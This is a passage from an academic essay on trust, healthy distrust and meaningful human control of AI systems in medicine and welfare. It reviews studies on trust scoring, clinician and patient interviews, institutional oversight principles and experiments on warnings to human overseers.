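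Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, are more ambitious. They think that self-assessments like ALTAI are too subjective, and they propose to score trustworthiness with two algorithms for ranking web pages. PageRank treats a page as important if other important pages link to it. TrustRank starts from pages that people have picked out as trustworthy and passes trust along the links. Papademas and colleagues draw an AI system as a network in the same way. The nodes are the system's components and the aspects of an ALTAI requirement, such as accuracy or a fallback plan, and the links show which depends on which. The trust score of a node *p* is

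TR(*p*) = (1 − α) · S(*p*) + α · Σ TR(*q*) / L(*q*)

Here S(*p*) is 1 if the assessor has put *p* on the trusted list and 0 otherwise. The sum covers every node *q* that links to *p*, and L(*q*) is the number of links that leave *q*. The factor α sets how much the links count compared with the list. The algorithm repeats the calculation until the scores settle, rescaling them each time so that they add up to one.

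The choice of trusted list has a very large effect on the scores. In a made-up example about technical robustness, accuracy scores 0.1848 when the trusted list consists of accuracy and reliability. If the assessor replaces accuracy on the list with the fallback plan, accuracy's score drops to zero. One component scores 0.0930 with one list and 0.2085 with another, even though the system is the same. Papademas and colleagues concede that choosing the list by hand is subjective, and they doubt that any assessment could work without some human oversight. The method therefore moves the assessor's opinion from the answers on a checklist to the trusted list and the links, rather than removing it.

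More seriously, the formula doesn't account for how well any component works. Because the scores always add up to one, a system in which every part is broken gets the same scores as a working system with the same links and the same trusted list. The method might still help engineers find components worth monitoring, such as those that many others depend on but that have few connections to trusted ones. But the scores can't show that a system deserves trust, let alone cause a patient to trust it. Papademas and colleagues have tried the method only on hypothetical systems, and they accept that links alone can't capture everything trustworthiness involves.

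Someone would still have to tell the patient about a better score. Kaminski points out that most people learn how reliable a system is from experts, and that the score means something to them only if they already trust those experts. Experts also disagree and are sometimes careless. He doesn't think anyone can avoid this circularity, but he considers it less of a problem for people whose sources are in fact trustworthy.

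### Whether a leap has to be blind

Even if the evidence never settles whether to trust something, people can still have reasons to trust it, and some reasons are much stronger than others. Kaminski insists that trust has grounds, although not always good ones. A person can also stay alert after making the leap. According to Möllering (2006), in *Why do we trust?*, people who trust set uncertainty aside knowing that they may have to bring it back if the facts contradict them. They can also start small. For example, a hospital could run the digital tumour board alongside the ordinary one for a year before letting it influence anybody's treatment.

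Radiologists seem to want something like this. For *Trust and stakeholder perspectives on the implementation of AI tools* (2023), Bergquist, Rolandsson and colleagues interviewed 25 people at a large Swedish university hospital and organisations that work with it, 19 of whom developed, introduced or used AI in radiology. They sorted 265 passages about trust into four themes: how well AI fits with an organisation's other systems and practices (81 passages), reliability (64), transparency (61) and checks on quality (59). Developers can do relatively little about the largest theme, since it includes whether hospitals can share data and keep control of them. One interviewee, who wanted every system tested locally, said, "We cannot just buy them and trust them."

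Bergquist and colleagues conclude that trust can be approached as a leap of faith rather than as absolute certainty, which may be neither achievable nor desirable. Cano Abadía and Goisauf (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, take this to mean that the leap isn't blind, because people can name what they need before they trust. That seems right, and it gives checklists a use. A hospital shouldn't trust a system it hasn't tested on its own patients, and a checklist can remind staff of this, even though completing the list won't make them trust the system.

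The interviews are better evidence about the conditions than about the leap, because "leap of faith" is the researchers' phrase. They chose their interviewees for their varied expertise, not to represent radiologists in general. Bergquist and colleagues note that some uses need less trust than others. When software outlines a growth on a brain scan, a doctor can check the outline against the image, so she has less need to trust the software, as Simmel would have expected.

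Trust that isn't blind ought to be somewhat fragile. *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology* describes clinicians who were cautiously willing to use a new AI system, one of whom thought it would be almost negligent not to look at it. Once the system was in use, trainee doctors reported false alarms, too much output and missed findings, and one said, "It's too junior at the moment." Their trust declined because the system didn't live up to its promise. Braun and colleagues could count this as evidence that trust is fragile, but warranted trust should be fragile in this way, whereas a blind leap would have survived the false alarms.

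Patients usually have less information than radiologists for judging an AI system. For *Indecision on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2025), Schneider, Liedtke and colleagues held three online focus groups with a total of 18 German patients, one group each for kidney disease, surgery and ventilation at home. The participants came from self-help groups, so they were probably more involved in their care than most patients. They discussed imaginary cases, and none had experience with the kind of AI system described.

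The patients said that they trusted doctors for their training and experience, such as having done "around 800 colonoscopies". Some also mentioned a gut feeling, which Schneider and colleagues describe as a leap of faith, but this feeling was about doctors, not AI. When the patients considered what might make an AI system trustworthy, they talked mainly about its performance. One participant in the surgery group said they had to trust the surgeon either way, because a patient could do nothing about it. This is hardly a leap of faith, since someone with no alternative may go through with an operation without trusting anybody. Consent therefore isn't good evidence of trust.

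Schneider and colleagues found that when patients saw the software as the doctor's tool, their trust in it was mostly trust in the doctor. This suggests that many patients would take only one leap of faith, towards a person, and that "trust in AI" may be a misleading name for it. But patients who saw the software as a second opinion didn't know what to do when it contradicted the doctor. "I would be completely lost," said a participant in the kidney group. Gut feeling is little help here, because it concerns only one of the two sources of advice. The woman with breast cancer might sensibly ask for another doctor who hasn't seen the score if the digital tumour board recommends surgery and her oncologist recommends radiotherapy.

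## Distrust and human control

In *Misplaced Trust and Distrust*, Starke and Ienca say that a person distrusts a system with regard to some task when she has judged that it doesn't deserve trust for that task. This is stronger than an absence of trust. A patient who asks to see a second doctor needn't distrust the first one, since she may just not know enough yet to trust him or his software.

Distrust also differs from doubt about accuracy. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, imagine a health insurer that uses AI to score each customer's risk of future illness, and raises premiums or refuses cover based on the scores. A customer may accept that the scores are accurate and still distrust the system, because the insurer would profit if they were too high. Conversely, most people doubt long-range weather forecasts without distrusting the forecasters.

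In *A Leap of Faith*, Braun and colleagues write that distrust enables people to forgo a technology, constrain its power and exercise meaningful human control. The abstract has no examples, so the cases below are only possible illustrations of this claim.

### Forgoing a technology

Suppose a hospital offers a patient from an ethnic minority a diagnosis by AI, and she learns that the AI's developers trained it only on data from other populations. Starke and Ienca use a similar case as their example of justified distrust. The patient has good reason to ask for a doctor's diagnosis instead, whereas someone who merely lacked trust might have accepted the AI's diagnosis to avoid a fuss.

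Distrust isn't necessary for refusing a technology, since people also refuse because of the price or because they prefer the old way. It also doesn't give anyone the power to refuse. Braun and colleagues presumably mean that distrust motivates people to look for alternatives and insist on having them.

This patient's distrust ought to fade if the developers retrain the system on suitable data and it then works well for people like her. Paaßen and colleagues are more interested in distrust that should remain after such repairs. They use "healthy distrust" to mean a careful or negative stance, partly rational and partly emotional, towards a particular use of AI in a particular social setting, when that stance is appropriate. The insurer's customer has this kind of distrust because, even if independent agencies have certified the system against every requirement, the insurer still gains from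 high scores. She may also think that a machine should never make decisions with such high stakes. She objects to what the insurer does with the score, and might be glad of it if her own doctor used it to decide which screening tests to offer her.

This explains how a system could do well on every question in ALTAI and people could still be right to distrust it. But much depends on which distrust counts as "healthy". Paaßen and colleagues include the mere intuition that something isn't right, and prejudice can feel like that too. They answer that all distrust relies on trusting something else, so we should look at what that is. A doctor who rejects an AI diagnosis because it conflicts with her experience of the disease is trusting something relevant, while a patient who rejects it because of a rumour about the manufacturer's religion is not. This test handles clear cases well, but experience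 can also mislead, and Paaßen and colleagues admit that many people lack the knowledge or social position to find a sound basis for distrust.

People often can't realistically refuse a system once an institution has adopted it. Paaßen and colleagues point out that people can be forced to follow results they distrust by workplace rules or because they are applying for welfare. Maggetti (2026), in *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems*, calls opt-outs in the public sector "rare and costly". For example, if a welfare office scores all applications by computer, a claimant can avoid the score only by giving up the money.

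Paaßen and colleagues describe her position with a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. A risk is a possible loss that results from one's own decision, whereas a danger comes from outside. The officials took a risk when they bought the system, but the claimant is only in danger. Luhmann connects trust only with risk, so on his view it makes no sense to ask her to trust the system. Her distrust would have been more useful while the office was deciding whether to buy it, which fits Braun and colleagues' emphasis on public deliberation.

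### Constraining its power

Even if the claimant can't refuse, other people can limit what the system does to her. Reinhardt argues that democracies already constrain their own institutions in this way. Liberal democracies are committed to respecting each person's agency, so their social arrangements must be ones everyone could accept. They use checks and balances, which Reinhardt calls "institutionalized forms of distrust", to stop any institution from abusing its power. AI systems are now part of the same arrangements, so she suggests we may need binding standards, mandatory audits and monitoring rather than more trust.

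Binding rules also give developers a reason to behave well that doesn't depend on winning trust. Reinhardt warns that calls for more trust can be a way to avoid strict laws. She concludes only that further research might show that we need institutionalised distrust instead of more trust in AI.

This is a slightly odd use of "distrust". The law would require an audit of a company's books even if the auditor suspected nobody there. The distrust lies in the design of the institution, whose founders assumed that some people would cheat. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka describes a "paradox of democracy" in which such designs support trust, since people have better reason to trust a government if its constitution guards against officials abusing their power.

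Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, applies Sztompka's idea to the people who supervise AI. The drafts of the AI Act that Laux discusses required effective human oversight of high-risk systems but didn't explain how to achieve it. Research suggests that overseers often follow bad advice from algorithms, reject good advice and judge its accuracy poorly. They may also have the wrong incentives. Laux therefore proposes six principles for institutions that don't assume their overseers are competent or well motivated: justification of the oversight, ideally with tests of whether it works; rotation of auditors; decisions made by groups; limits on each body's powers; a way for people to appeal; and disclosure of how the oversight works.

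In the welfare office example, a caseworker checks each score before the office acts on it, and an outside firm audits the results every year. The caseworker may approve everything because she has three minutes per case, and the firm may be lenient because it wants the office's business next year. Under Laux's principles, the office would test whether its caseworkers catch mistakes, publish the results, change auditors from time to time and let claimants appeal. None of this requires the claimant to understand the software. These measures do involve trade-offs, since a new auditor is more independent but knows less about the system.

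### Exercising meaningful human control

Hummel and Braun later worked with Hille on what "meaningful human control" means in medicine. Their paper, *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* (Hille, Hummel and Braun, 2023), starts from a definition by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, on which people rather than computers should ultimately control the relevant decisions and so be morally responsible for them. The idea comes from debates about autonomous weapons. Having a person somewhere in the process is not enough, because that person may have poor information, too little time or no way to change the outcome.

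Hille and colleagues take from the literature the example of an app that diagnoses COVID-19. For a meaningful review, a person (ideally a health professional) should be able to analyse what led the app to its result, and then override it or refer it to a specialist. A nurse who has to confirm hundreds of results an hour can't do that, even if the app does nothing without her approval.

To find out how writers on health use the concept, Hille and colleagues searched five databases up to September 2021 for texts that combined the exact phrase with words such as "medical" or "clinic". They also went through an existing collection of AI ethics guidelines. The database search produced 583 records, and screening both sets left 42 texts. They coded 168 passages for matters such as who makes control possible, who exercises it, what it is for and who checks it.

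Most passages were vague. Of the 168, 124 gave no purpose for the control, and 28 of the 42 texts contained only one or two paragraphs on the subject. Clinicians appeared as the people in control 25 times, but patients only five times. Hille and colleagues conclude that there is no robust concept of meaningful human control for health yet. Because they searched for one phrase, they may have missed writers who discuss the same problem under the name "human oversight", but their finding about the phrase itself is convincing.

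They propose to think about control as three connected activities: enabling it, exercising it and evaluating it. In surgery with a robot that can work partly on its own, designers and lawmakers enable control, for instance by ensuring that the surgeon can take over and is trained to do so. The surgeon exercises it by choosing among the robot's proposed strategies and watching the operation. The patient may also exercise some control by deciding whether to consent, but she may need to know when the surgeon can overrule the robot to do that. Someone should then evaluate whether the surgeon really had control, especially if the patient comes to harm, but the texts in the review contain very little about who that should be.

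Hille and colleagues also warn of a "labelling gap". A surgeon might have full control of a robot even though using it on a particular patient would be irresponsible. If hospitals treat "under meaningful human control" as a seal of approval, they may skip the question of whether they should use the system at all. The label "trustworthy" carries much the same danger. The essay's claim that distrust enables meaningful control is also hard to assess in medicine until someone has settled what such control involves.

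### Whether control needs distrust or only vigilance

A surgeon can watch a robot closely without distrusting it. Paaßen and colleagues think that overseers need "some level of distrust", because they have to expect failures in order to intervene. But someone can expect occasional failures and still trust the system overall. Part of the disagreement is about words, since some psychologists count vigilance as a feature of distrust. It is more useful to ask whether making people wary helps them catch errors better.

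Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested this with 131 people in four experiments. Participants sorted images, first alone and then with advice that supposedly came from an AI. In one version they decided whether pictures were real or AI-generated, and in another they sorted abstract shapes. Partway through, the advice fell from 90% correct to 45%. The researchers told some participants at the start to stay sceptical and check every piece of advice. These participants still followed wrong advice 44% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, and the advice improved their overall performance slightly less. This suggests that a disclaimer may not produce good oversight, though the participants were laypeople with little at stake, so the result may not apply to doctors.

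In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) got better results from warnings. In three experiments, participants pretended to be clinicians and classified tissue samples with help from a biased system. People who learned how often the AI was wrong were less likely to follow its mistakes than people who learned how often it was right, although the two figures were equivalent. A general warning about errors and bias also made people less likely to pick up the AI's bias. But in the third experiment, people with AI support still made more errors than people who worked alone.

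The difference may come from how easily participants could check the advice. With the tissue samples, they only had to see which of two colours was more common, so a wary person could spot a mistake. Wariness is less useful to someone who can't tell good advice from bad. Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026), in *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, note that a person who always knew when the AI was wrong might not need it.

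Peters and colleagues distinguish healthy distrust from outright distrust, which can lead people to reject correct information. They also discuss the psychologist Ruth Mayo's alternative, an "evaluative mindset" in which people pause before they accept or reject a claim. This mindset seems closer to what good overseers need. Distrust may motivate them to pause, but they also need time, knowledge and the authority to act on what they find.

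### The costs of distrust

If people distrust a system that deserves their trust, they may lose its benefits. Starke and Ienca set out eight cases, which differ in whether someone trusts or distrusts, whether the system deserves trust, and whether the person's reasons are good. They think only two are right: trusting a trustworthy system and distrusting an untrustworthy one, both for good reasons.

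Some misplaced distrust looks sensible, such as when a patient gives up on a well-tested system because it made one dangerous recommendation that departs from medical guidelines. She should ignore that recommendation but not abandon the system. Other cases are plainly irrational, such as when a patient rejects an accurate tool because of an antisemitic conspiracy theory about the company's chief executive. He mostly harms himself, whereas if he rejected a Black doctor out of racism, he would also wrong the doctor.

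This objection shows that forgoing a technology isn't good in itself, but it doesn't refute Braun and colleagues, who claim only that distrust has fruitful aspects. A patient can still have the right to refuse a tool even when refusing is unwise, as with any other treatment, and an institution can try to correct her mistake while leaving the choice to her.

Paaßen and colleagues consider a related objection about how long an institution should wait for everyone to overcome their distrust before it uses a system. They think the delay is often worthwhile, given the record of discrimination, data theft and surveillance involving AI. Their argument is persuasive for the insurer's risk scores but much less so for an accurate cancer test, where people could die because of a year's delay.

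Maggetti thinks who has the final say should depend on which mistake would be worse. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly dismissed a computer's warning of an American missile attack. Maggetti imagines a fully automatic system in his place that acts on the false warning and starts a nuclear war. Because acting on a false alarm would be catastrophic, a human should have a veto. But he also imagines an AI at Chernobyl that can only advise the operators, who silence its warnings. In that case failing to act is the worse mistake, so he suggests an automatic shutdown that operators can't override.

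Greater human control therefore isn't always safer. When Maggetti says the shutdown system distrusts its operators, he means only that it treats their instructions as unreliable. His scenarios are thought experiments, and the short answers he collected from three chatbots to check their plausibility add little support. The principle is still useful, though it is harder to apply in a welfare office, where the system can wrongly stop a family's payments or miss a fraud. Maggetti accepts that regulators often have to guard against both kinds of error at once, and that the choice between them is political.

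He recommends "watchful trust", which combines trust with vigilant oversight. *Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance* (Lahusen, Maggetti and Slavkovik, 2024) had already discussed it in connection with public authorities' use of AI. This attitude is sensible for a regulator, who can inspect a system and order changes. A welfare claimant can be just as watchful, but she needs someone with those powers to act on her complaint.
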